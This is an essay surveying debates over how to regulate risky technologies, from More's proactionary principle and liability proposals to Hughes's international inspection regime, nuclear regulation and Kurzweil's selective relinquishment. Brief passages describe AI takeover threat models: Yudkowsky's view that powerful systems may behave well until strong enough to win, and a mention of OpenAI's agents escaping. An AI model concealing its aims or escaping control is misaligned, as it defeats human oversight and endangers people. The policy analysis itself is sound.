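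Triage puts known threats to health and the environment ahead of hypothetical ones. A health ministry would repair wells that are poisoning villagers before paying for research into whether a new food additive might make someone ill. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it is a less reliable guide to new technologies, because a disaster that has never happened remains hypothetical no matter how good the argument for expecting it.

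More argues for symmetrical treatment, meaning that natural and technological risks should count equally. Regulators should treat a plant toxin and an equally poisonous synthetic chemical alike. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames's finding that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones. Under the same rule, regulators judging a new vaccine must give the disease it would prevent as much weight as its side effects.

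Proportionality is the hardest component to apply to a catastrophe. Max More would consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", and would then discount the harm if people could adapt to it. If a new detergent gives many users a mild rash, the harm is not severe enough, so the detergent might need a label but not a ban. Suppose instead that an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people. The expected loss is a million lives, but an official who regards one in a thousand as insignificant would not consider restricting the experiment.

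Prioritisation, which tells officials how to choose among protective measures, makes the problem worse. Risks to "human and other intelligent life" come before risks to other species, and threats to human health generally come before threats to the environment alone. Immediate threats also come before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. These preferences conflict over superintelligence, because the harm that prohibitionists fear is irreversible but also uncertain and, when More was writing, distant. He tells officials to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which could justify strict precautions against an unlikely disaster. But his threshold for proportionality could rule out those precautions before anyone calculated their value.

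In November 2005 More sent a nearly final version to the extropians' mailing list and asked for comments. It had ten components, up from seven in an earlier version. He had merged triage into prioritisation and added "Respect Tradeoffs", under which people should weigh risks and benefits for themselves wherever feasible. This addition makes the principle more libertarian. Two patients could reasonably make different choices about the same experimental drug, for example, but the component is little help when one person's choice exposes everyone else to the danger.

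More accepted some restrictions. He wanted people to check new technologies for harm and remove harmful ones where necessary, without stopping innovators from developing others. For technologies with mixed effects, he generally preferred compensation and repair to prohibition. He argued that if past societies had applied the precautionary principle widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays. That is a reasonable objection to a rule that demands proof of complete safety, but not to the Rio Declaration, which limits precaution to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures.

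### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, turned a similar idea into a programme for lawmakers. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he treats "permissionless innovation" and More's principle as two names for the same idea, that innovators are innocent until proven guilty.

Thierer's main argument is that engineers improve a design by finding out how it fails, so a rule that forbids trials also prevents them from learning. Regulators who write rules in advance may restrict harmless products and still miss the harms that nobody foresaw. Their rules also tend to stay in place after circumstances change. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that federal agencies had never updated 68% of their regulations. He prefers voluntary standards and remedies that apply after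 harm occurs, such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer-protection law.

X-rays show both the strength and the limits of this argument. Early users suffered burns and cancers, and doctors learned to use shielding and lower doses. The errors harmed some people terribly, but others survived to correct the practice. Thierer accepts that trial and error would be too dangerous in some cases, and he would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons already met this test and that the precautionary principle was the right default for them.

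The scope of Thierer's test depends on how the word "or" in that list is read. If one property is enough, the test covers cars and kitchen knives, which threaten life and limb. If a harm must have all of them, the test excludes almost any danger that has not yet occurred. A loss of control over superintelligence would be catastrophic and irreversible, but experts disagree about whether it is probable or close. The test therefore doesn't settle the case of superintelligence, over which prohibitionists and libertarians most disagree.

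His proposals for AI are less radical than the slogan. Thierer (2025) told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that America should keep its "try-first" approach and reject Europe's "regulate-first" one. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 bills on AI, including over 130 in New York. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. States could still use their general laws to punish harmful uses. Two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would oversee the safety and security of frontier models. Congress could give them more money and authority, and could consider transparency requirements and tailored liability rules.

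If that authority included the power to block an unsafe model, Thierer's plan would contain some anticipatory regulation, though still well short of a ban. His earlier study, R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, applies More's argument of 2000 to states, arguing that no major power will agree to hold back while its adversaries advance. Thierer accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

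In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill that Max More had most reason to fear. The act would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is lower than the Superintelligence Statement's because a system need not surpass people to meet it.

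Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman replied in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to prison terms of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They also accuse Sanders of inconsistency, because he had earlier proposed funding public programmes from AI companies' profits, which a pause would shrink. They cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032 to show how large the cost could be. But someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone can accept that figure and still support the bill, so the economic argument persuades only people who already think the danger is small or manageable.

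### Failed prophecies of doom

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, supports this view with a list of failed predictions in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Two years later the head of the Smithsonian Institution, S. Dillon Ripley, forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. Bailey was answering an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. They said developers should proceed only once confident that the effects would be positive. Bailey thought this required nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have.

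His examples are good evidence that intelligent people can be confidently wrong about disasters, and Joy's forecast for nanotechnology would fit the list. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody could compile a list that included a correct prediction of it. The list would contain only failures even if the danger had been real. Russell also gave humanity a 25% chance of survival, and events with a 25% chance often happen. If an optimist had put the chance at 99%, survival would have been about four times as likely on the optimist's estimate as on Russell's, which is some evidence for the optimist but not conclusive.

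People have underestimated the dangers of new technologies too. Manufacturers defended asbestos and leaded petrol for decades while both were killing people. If humans are as bad at foresight as Bailey believes, they should also distrust predictions that a technology will be manageable. In 2023, Bailey reassured readers that GPT-4 could reason about a topic only when someone prompted it, three years before the escape of OpenAI's agents that Miotti described.

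Bailey's better argument, which Thierer also makes, is that OpenAI was following the normal way to make a technology safe by releasing weaker systems first and learning from them. The dispute then returns to Yudkowsky's claim that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, which listing old prophecies does not settle.

### A state that encourages risk

The sociologist Steve Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska defend the proactionary principle without More's preference for a small state. According to David and Meredith's *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Lipinska complain that precautionary concerns about harm hold back human potential. Drawing on the risky and often violent experiments of earlier generations, Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, thinks societies should encourage people to take comparable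 risks today, but should do better at monitoring the results, publicising them and compensating the victims.

Under More's scheme, the state mostly leaves innovators alone and courts make them pay for the damage they do, while under Fuller's, the state promotes the experiments and ensures that people who suffer from them get something in return. Multiverse Minutiae's *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021) reprints passages from another Fuller essay that describe a welfare state rebuilt to support "securitized risk taking". The title of Fuller's essay casts precautionaries as the new right and proactionaries as the new left.

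Suppose a trial of a new gene therapy injures a hundred volunteers and ruins the small company that ran it. Under More's approach, the volunteers might win in court but collect very little. Under Fuller's, the state could compensate them from public funds, and the published results would help the next researchers. But a company has less reason to be careful when taxpayers cover the cost of its mistakes. Libertarians would also object to the taxes, and to a government that encourages citizens to take risks it considers useful. Compensation also does little for people who die, and the state could not pay it if a disaster destroyed the state along with the victims.

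### Liability instead of an AI agency

More made his own proposals for AI in a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity". He restated them in a comment on *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), a critical response by the futurist David Wood, who thought More had underestimated the ways AI could cause ruin. More would hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law (including product recall), common-law remedies, property and contract law, and insurance. He acknowledged that these measures would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. But he opposed a central department of AI because he expected its officials to be over-cautious or to serve the industry they regulated.

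Liability works by changing a developer's costs. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, explains the problem in terms of externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. If OpenAI sells a product and a customer's use of it harms a third person, the price does not include that person's loss. If courts make developers pay for such harms, developers have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, and officials don't have to know in advance which precautions those are.

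This reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and better testing would remove the risk for $10 million. The average damage is $50 million, so the testing is worth its cost. But a company with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own average loss is only $5 million and it saves money by skipping the tests. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the product could kill everyone, liability adds no deterrent against that outcome, since there would be no claimants and no court. The company's directors would still not want to die, but their lives are a tiny part of what they would be risking.

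Recall has a similar gap, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem. An insurer with more money than the developer would charge a higher premium for a riskier system, and might refuse cover until the developer had tested it. In a forum discussion titled *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, one participant argues that anyone who sells a product with great potential for misuse should insure the rest of the world against it, and that if the seller cannot do so, the product is too dangerous to sell. But no insurer could pay for the end of civilisation. Also, a developer who must buy cover before starting work needs the insurer's permission, so the system would resemble licensing by a private company instead of an agency.

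To address the harder problem, Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose that for every disaster costing $1 trillion there would be a thousand lesser accidents of the same kind. If courts added $1 billion to the damages in each lesser accident, developers would on average pay for the disaster before it occurred. This is the best reply More has, because it leaves safety decisions to developers and makes them answer for more than they could pay after a catastrophe.

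The plan still requires lesser accidents to come first, and to resemble the disaster closely enough for a jury to see the connection. Yudkowsky expects that the most dangerous systems may behave well until they are strong enough to win. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something unprecedented, a kind of forecast Bailey thinks people cannot make. A small company might be unable to pay even the added damages, so the plan also needs compulsory insurance.

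Some supporters of innovation fear that liability would restrain developers too much. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes much of the software industry's success to its unusual freedom from lawsuits, and warns that tort law could bring the industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt". A developer facing unpredictable juries might prefer a clear rule from an agency, so More's reliance on liability is not always a lighter burden than regulation. Liability gives developers a flexible incentive to avoid ordinary accidents, but deterring a catastrophe requires compulsory insurance or very large punitive awards, and either could stop a project before it had hurt anyone.

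### The January 2026 debate

More put his case directly to Yudkowsky at the Humanity+ debate, organised by the Human+ AI Project. Kurzweil opened the event, and the four speakers had no moderator. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, gives the fullest account of the arguments.

More asked whether Yudkowsky's prediction applied only to systems like today's language models. Yudkowsky said it applied to any "black box", meaning a system whose inner workings its makers cannot read. More then asked why several AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against people. He suggested they might settle for good-enough results or make trade-offs among many aims. Yudkowsky answered that a system with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would look the same to humans as a system with one. He gave the example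 of Bill Gates, who wants many things but is not going to give you a billion dollars.

That reply shows that having many goals does not make a system safe, but not that every system's goals would leave people out, which was the other half of More's question. To support that second claim, Yudkowsky relies on his view that developers cannot choose the goals of a black box. More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He added that the control needed to prevent AI everywhere would itself threaten human freedom.

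Anders Sandberg took a position between them. He compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that a danger must pass through every slice to cause harm. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail and thought the practical question was how many layers people could add. Antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without a central authority, whereas nuclear weapons need central control. Sandberg suspected that AI lay in between. He thought treaties had more force than people suppose, but expected AI to become harder to monitor as it needed less equipment.

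Sandberg also said that he had come close to synthesising a bioweapon with a language model's help, and that a biosecurity researcher had turned pale on hearing about his reading. A summary of an anecdote is weak evidence, but it concerns the danger that More had called insignificant in 2000. Yudkowsky spoke of a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls by one IQ point every 18 months. According to Mindplex, the reply was to build a "technological immune system". This repeats the exchange between Joy and Drexler over a shield for the biosphere, although vaccines, unlike that shield, already exist.

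Natasha Vita-More argued for what she called bilateral alignment, in which people give some consideration to the preferences AI systems express instead of only restraining them. She also favoured merging with AI over fearing it. Yudkowsky was more favourable to improving humans than to building machines. He said that many people start out friendly and that observers can tell whether they have become smarter, whereas good behaviour in a weak AI is little evidence of what a stronger one will do. He was also receptive to Sandberg's idea of copying human brains into software. A hundred very cautious copies might modify one of the group, watch the result and proceed from there.

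Yudkowsky concluded that the four differed in their predictions, not their values. More had told Joy in 2000 that they disagreed about both, and Yudkowsky would be entirely right only if More gave up his old view of mere survival. But More's main arguments in 2026 concerned facts: whether different AIs would become hostile, whether people could correct them in time, and how many lives advanced AI might save. If he came to share Yudkowsky's predictions, he would consider the harm both probable and severe, and little in the proactionary principle would then require him to oppose a halt.

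## The case for anticipatory regulation

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared Joy's fears but agreed with More that humanity would never relinquish such useful technologies. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he called for international agencies to inspect laboratories, control access to dangerous tools and enforce safety rules before a disaster happened.

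### Why Hughes rejected both bans and voluntary codes

Hughes first gave evidence that the danger was real. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed 100% of infected mice, and the genomes of influenza, plague and anthrax were already public. He considered runaway nanomachines more speculative. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had estimated that they could eat the Earth's living matter in about a week, but had also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Hughes thought that even a slight chance of such a catastrophe called for serious precautions.

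Hughes did not expect governments to adopt bans, because the same technologies could cure diseases, supply energy and make industry cleaner. He had concluded from the history of arms control that states do not give up technologies with valuable peaceful uses. A ban would also prevent defensive research, since scientists cannot easily develop a smallpox vaccine without handling smallpox. Countries that broke the ban would still have their weapons. Nature also poses risks, such as new epidemics and asteroid impacts. Hughes thought that over several decades, giving up technology might be more dangerous than developing it.

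These reasons are stronger against giving up a whole field than against banning a single product, especially one that would be no use as a defence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe of superintelligence. A government can forbid nearly everyone to make smallpox and still let a few secure laboratories work on vaccines.

Hughes also thought that voluntary codes were too weak. He welcomed professional ethics and national export limits as first steps that could gain time, but a code binds only those who accept it, and he worried most about secret military programmes and terrorists. He thought that only international agencies with powers to verify and enforce could control them, and that these agencies would have to exist before the threat did. Societies learned to regulate cars and medicines partly from the deaths these products caused, but Hughes did not want to wait for a potentially apocalyptic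 event before making rules.

### Inspection, tracking and force

Hughes's proposed regime would go well beyond the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear programmes for hidden weapons work. A dangerous biology laboratory can be far smaller than a uranium enrichment plant, so he wanted to track tools and materials as well as inspect buildings. The Harvard biologist George Church had suggested how to do this for machines that synthesise DNA. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories and register every machine with an international authority. Hughes also wanted laboratories to keep records of their specimens and vet their staff, and he would let only vetted engineers see the source code of future nanofactories.

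Automated systems would look for whatever the inspectors missed. Satellites could search for heat from runaway nanomachines, as Freitas had proposed, and the World Health Organization already ran a network for spotting new epidemics. Hughes suggested that the companies and volunteers who fight computer viruses could work with police to watch for software that had begun to act on its own. He conceded that the term "facility" made no sense for AI research, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's computer networks, which would obviously reduce privacy.

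Under Hughes's plan, countries that refused to comply would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force, about as severe as those in Yudkowsky's treaty. The main difference is that Hughes would let inspected laboratories continue their work. But his plan also contains some prohibitions, including a form of relinquishment. Hughes wanted authorities to review certain research before publication and remove dangerous details. He noted that Kurzweil and Joy, who had disagreed about relinquishment in 2000, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome in 2005.

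Inspectors would not be enough without vaccines, sensors and other defences, but companies have little reason to develop products for a disaster that may never come. The United States launched Project BioShield in 2004 to pay for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, but drug companies doubted that products sold mainly to the government would make enough money. Hughes therefore wanted public funding for defensive research and a special tax on companies that profit from potentially catastrophic technologies. He rejected the libertarian claim that his regime would stifle science, pointing out that most twentieth-century innovation came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories that already worked under regulation.

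### Open societies and political feasibility

Hughes argued that open democracies are better at detecting threats because trade unions and civic groups can investigate a suspicious laboratory or an unusual pattern of disease and raise the alarm, which people under authoritarian rule often cannot do. This is plausible for dangers that workers or neighbours can see. The argument is weaker for classified research, which democracies also conduct. It is also in some tension with his plan to censor some publications, because outsiders cannot criticise work they are not allowed to read.

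He admitted that in 2006 a call for powerful international agencies might sound as "quixotic" as a call to abolish the technologies. He replied that political forecasts are often wrong. Seventeen years earlier, most people had expected the Cold War to last well into the next century, but then the Soviet Union collapsed.

That answer weakens Hughes's case against bans. If politics could change enough for states to accept intrusive inspections backed by force, it might also change enough for them to accept a prohibition. Hughes can still reply that states would give up less under regulation, because a country that opens its laboratories to inspectors keeps the medicines and industries that a ban would take away. This reply is strong for biotechnology but weaker for a technology whose most valuable version is also the one that states most want to keep secret.

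### Reynolds on nanotechnology

Glenn Reynolds, a libertarian law professor at the University of Tennessee, also rejected prohibition but wanted much lighter rules than Hughes did. The Pacific Research Institute, a San Francisco think tank, published his study in November 2002. As UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) reported, he compared an absolute ban, secret military development, and modest regulation of civilian research. He preferred the last. A revised version, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), gives his full reasoning. It also mentions leaving nanotechnology to general safety law, which Reynolds thought politically unlikely whatever its merits.

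He found four problems with a ban:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the research that leads to them legal, while a broader one would catch computer chips and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers used computers and microscopes that many laboratories built themselves, so inspectors would have no unusual equipment to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Scientists would need approval for any work close to the forbidden area, which would slow legitimate research without stopping illegal projects.
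- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of research could still leave a few hostile states with a monopoly on the technology and everyone else without defences.

These objections are stronger for some technologies than for others. Concealment was a serious problem for nanotechnology in 2003, but it is less of one for an AI model that takes thousands of expensive chips to train. The objection about perfection, like More's argument against partial compliance, assumes that whoever breaks the ban gains a usable weapon.

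Reynolds thought secrecy would cause other problems. American law treated some nuclear information as "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and discovered its staff could not legally look at their own invention without security clearance. Military programmes also have fewer outsiders to find their mistakes. Reynolds worried that officials with a monopoly on nanotechnology might offer secret treatments for ageing to their political supporters.

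Reynolds took early genetic engineering as his model for modest regulation. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to experiments that might create dangerous bacteria or viruses. They met the next year at Asilomar in California to draft safety guidelines, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. Many private companies followed the rules voluntarily. The epidemics critics had feared never came, and a large industry grew up. He called this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century.

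He recommended similar professional norms for nanotechnology, along with export controls, licences for the riskiest work and machines with safety built into their design. He praised draft guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit on whose board he sat. The guidelines require self-copying machines to be unable to reproduce in a natural environment, and companies that comply could get cheaper insurance.

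His evidence from biology is less conclusive than he suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the outcome partly to favourable conditions. Public agencies paid for much of the research, and the scientists belonged to a small, closely connected community that could debate the danger calmly. The article adds that experts knew so little about the risk that their decision to proceed may have been lucky. Competing, privately funded companies would be harder to persuade.

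Reynolds thought the main danger of nanotechnology was deliberate abuse, not accident, and professional ethics has the least influence on people who intend harm. He acknowledged that ethics was not enough and that determined people would evade licensing, as bombers do by mixing fuel oil with fertiliser. Hughes's inspectors would address this danger more directly. But if the technology stays weak or is slow to arrive, as assemblers have been, Reynolds's approach is far less burdensome.

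### Anticipatory governance

Scholars have since developed a broader approach called anticipatory governance. Unlike anticipatory regulation, it need not involve binding rules. The political scientist David Guston defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), he places it between the extremes of simply "doing" and "banning". The tools in between include licences, liability, treaties, standards and codes of conduct.

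Guston directed a centre at Arizona State University that received $6.2 million from the National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2010 to try the approach on nanotechnology. Its work had three main parts. In foresight, researchers described several plausible futures and discussed how to prepare for each, without predicting which would happen. One workshop considered a device that could detect signs of disease in blood or saliva before a patient felt ill, and the scientists developing it changed the focus of their research as a result. For public engagement, the centre held a citizens' forum on human enhancement at six places across the United States in 2008. For integration, social scientists joined laboratories to discuss the consequences of experiments while the work was under way. A related project coordinated twenty such studies in North America, Europe and East Asia, and some of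 the scientists changed their laboratory practice.

Foresight is the part of anticipatory regulation most open to doubt, because people know so little about a new technology, which is the starting point of Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger* (2012), Guston answers this doubt with the history of the atomic bomb. In January 1945 the chemist Michael Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were guests on a BBC programme when a listener asked about practical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic explosion was only a few months away. Polanyi later concluded that nobody can steer science, because its results are unpredictable. But another chemist, Frederick Soddy, had written about atomic energy as early as 1903 and by 1914 was warning students that people might use such research for evil. Guston thinks Soddy showed that scientists can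 prepare for several possible outcomes without knowing which will occur.

The story also shows that foresight alone can achieve little. Soddy failed to convince the public or his colleagues. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, anticipated the danger better than almost anyone. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. Six years later, fear of a German bomb led him to help start the American bomb program by arranging for Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of such a weapon.

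Governments have adopted much of this approach. In April 2024 science ministers meeting in Paris endorsed the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its framework has five elements:

1. guiding values, such as human rights and safety, which should inform research from the start;
2. strategic intelligence, which means scanning for new technologies and assessing their likely effects;
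3. engagement with the public and with affected groups;
4. agile regulation, which includes trials under a regulator's supervision and regular revision of the rules;
5. international cooperation.

Regulation usually begins when a company has a product to sell. The OECD wants governments to act earlier, while scientists are still setting research agendas and designing the technology. Supervised trials let regulators learn before they write permanent rules, which partly answers Thierer's complaint that regulation prevents trial and error.

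Compliance with the framework is voluntary. It encourages governments to consider principles, standards and codes of conduct as complements to law. Even the OECD's formal Recommendations carry only a moral and political commitment (Winickoff, 2023). Science|Business, which covered the Paris meeting, called the framework high-level and abstract and noted that China had not endorsed it.

Technologies that read or alter brain activity show the gap between anticipating a problem and regulating it. The OECD published guidelines for them in 2019, but over the next five years governments mostly produced further guidelines and declarations. Chile went further by writing protection for brain data into its constitution in 2021, and its supreme court later ordered a company to delete such data. But in 2024 Chile's science minister was still working out how to turn the constitutional right into enforceable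 regulation.

Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, thinks it is a mistake to assume that foresight must lead straight to new rules. That is fair, since the right response to an uncertain risk is sometimes more research. But Hughes's secret weapons programme would not change course because a citizens' forum disapproved. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defends the approach but accepts that it may not be a complete solution.

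Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that Congress and the federal agencies cannot keep up with new technology, and that informal, experimental "soft law" is filling the gap. Some libertarians prefer this arrangement. Soft law is easy to revise and does not need a powerful agency, but a company can ignore it when following it would be expensive.

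### The public-choice objection

Binding rules require officials to enforce them, and libertarians doubt that those officials will serve the public. Public-choice economists assume that politicians and civil servants respond to their own incentives, as business people do, and expect regulators to make two kinds of mistake.

One objection is that industries can capture the agencies that regulate them. A rule may be worth millions to a company but only a few cents to each consumer, so the company hires lobbyists while consumers ignore it. An agency also depends on the industry for technical information, and its staff may hope to work there later. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An established company may welcome expensive rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to follow. Hughes conceded part of this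 point, noting that the international body that sets food standards consults companies far more than public-health advocates.

The other comes from blame. Suppose an official approves a reactor and it melts down. The victims can be identified, journalists report their stories, and legislators demand to know who approved it. If the official instead delays a safe reactor for ten years, some people will die from the smoke of the coal plant that keeps running in its place. Nobody can tell which deaths the smoke caused, so nobody blames the official. An agency that wants to avoid criticism will therefore demand more safety than is justified.

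Capture makes regulators lenient and fear of blame makes them strict, but both can operate in an agency that goes easy on established companies and hard on newcomers. Reynolds, drawing on earlier work by Sunstein, describes the result as a paradox. New technologies are usually safer than old ones but politically easier to regulate, so strict rules on them can keep older, more dangerous ones in use. For example, if clean new cars become expensive, people keep driving dirty old ones. He adds that very demanding laws can lead officials to do less, because each rule becomes so burdensome to issue. American workplace regulators had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances they could have regulated.

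### Nuclear power as a test

American nuclear regulation has faced both accusations. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and police its safety, and critics thought it favoured the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since then, critics have more often complained that the regulator is too cautious.

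The case for that complaint begins with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected number of deaths from its radiation at zero. The NRC responded with extensive new requirements, some of which forced companies to alter reactors they were already building. Reactors finished in the following decade cost several times as much, after inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The two reactors it then approved at Vogtle in Georgia came into service about seven years late and cost roughly $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion.

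Meanwhile, coal plants kept running, and the same article estimates that their pollution killed 23,600 people in 2004. If reactors had replaced a tenth of that coal power, and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 2,400 fewer people would have died that year. The article also includes a hypothetical in which reactors of the Chernobyl type, run as badly as the original, replace every American coal plant. By its figures, three such disasters a year would kill about 12,100 people, fewer than coal killed in 2010. That comparison leaves out the cities and farmland that people would have to abandon, but it shows how many deaths the public tolerated from the older technology.

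Supporters of regulation reply that the NRC was not the only cause of the high costs. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. American companies also built many different designs, so they learned less from each reactor than France did with its standardised fleet. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

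Strict rules may also help explain why so few people have died, though *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that some of the precautions may be excessive or ineffective. Good results under strict rules do not show how many of the rules were necessary. To find out, regulators would have to relax some of them and see whether minor failures became more common.

The coal figures support regulation too. Annual deaths from coal fell by 10,400, or 44%, between 2004 and 2010, a drop the article attributes to tighter pollution controls. Regulators had been too lenient with coal for decades, and stricter rules were part of the remedy. The nuclear example is therefore better evidence that governments treat old and new dangers inconsistently than that they should stop regulating dangers in advance.

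Hughes drew a different lesson from nuclear power. In the 1950s Congress provided half a billion dollars of public insurance against reactor accidents but did not make companies develop a safe way to manage long-term waste. *Social Control of Technological Risks* likewise describes waste and the diversion of material for weapons as the most serious remaining risks. Officials were stricter about sudden accidents, for which the public would blame them, than about problems that would fall to their successors.

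Officials have reason to fear blame for a small accident, but nobody would be left to blame them for a disaster that killed everyone. An agency meant to prevent a global catastrophe might therefore spend its time on minor, visible harms and let an influential company take a far larger risk. Hughes expected popular pressure to keep regulators honest. The more recent *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, 2026) would add protection for whistleblowers, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and room for alternative institutions when one is captured.

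Congress tried to correct the bias towards caution more directly in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This brings the NRC closer to More's demand that officials count the losses from restriction. It also gives the NRC some responsibility for the industry's success, an arrangement that Congress abolished in 1974.

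## Selective restraint and building defences first

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, wanted people to give up only a few especially dangerous capabilities and to build defences against the remaining dangers. He often defended Joy's fears of engineered plagues and runaway machines against critics who thought such things impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that any disagreement with Joy was over the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how finely people should separate what they give up from what they keep.

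### Kurzweil's three levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil described three levels at which people could relinquish technology:

1. all technology, as Kaczynski wanted;
2. whole fields, such as nanotechnology, as Joy proposed;
3. particular dangerous capabilities within a field, such as a machine's ability to copy itself in the wild.

Kurzweil accepted only the last, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He argued that giving up all technology would return people to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that nearly everyone led until a couple of centuries ago. Giving up biotechnology alone would mean telling millions of cancer patients that researchers had stopped work on their treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He also did not think governments could close down nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it was the result of engineers in many industries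 making parts smaller for their own reasons. He quoted Kaczynski in support, agreeing that nobody can keep modern medicine while discarding the chemistry, physics and computing it depends on.

Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would push research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists might gain a monopoly on the expertise. "Unimpeded" is an overstatement, because a secret project cannot recruit openly or buy equipment freely, so a ban can slow the work without ending it. The argument is strongest when a small group needs little equipment and other people have already published most of what it needs to know. Such a group would ignore a narrow ban too, as More pointed out. But under a narrow ban, law-abiding scientists can keep working in the field, and they will know enough to build defences.

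Kurzweil therefore wanted several other protections, including regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance, and technological "immune" responses. As evidence for the last, he cited computer viruses, which people had at first feared would destroy the networks they infected. He estimated that by 2000 antivirus defences had kept the damage to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He expected critics to object that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this makes people more willing to release them and society more relaxed about stopping them, so the response to a lethal replicator would be far more intense.

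Defenders of computer networks could let the first machines fail, study the computer virus and send everyone else a fix. More effort cannot provide the same advantage in an epidemic, because people die while scientists are still working on the vaccine.

### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was the Foresight Institute's set of rules for nanotechnology. Drexler, Reynolds and ten others began drafting them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

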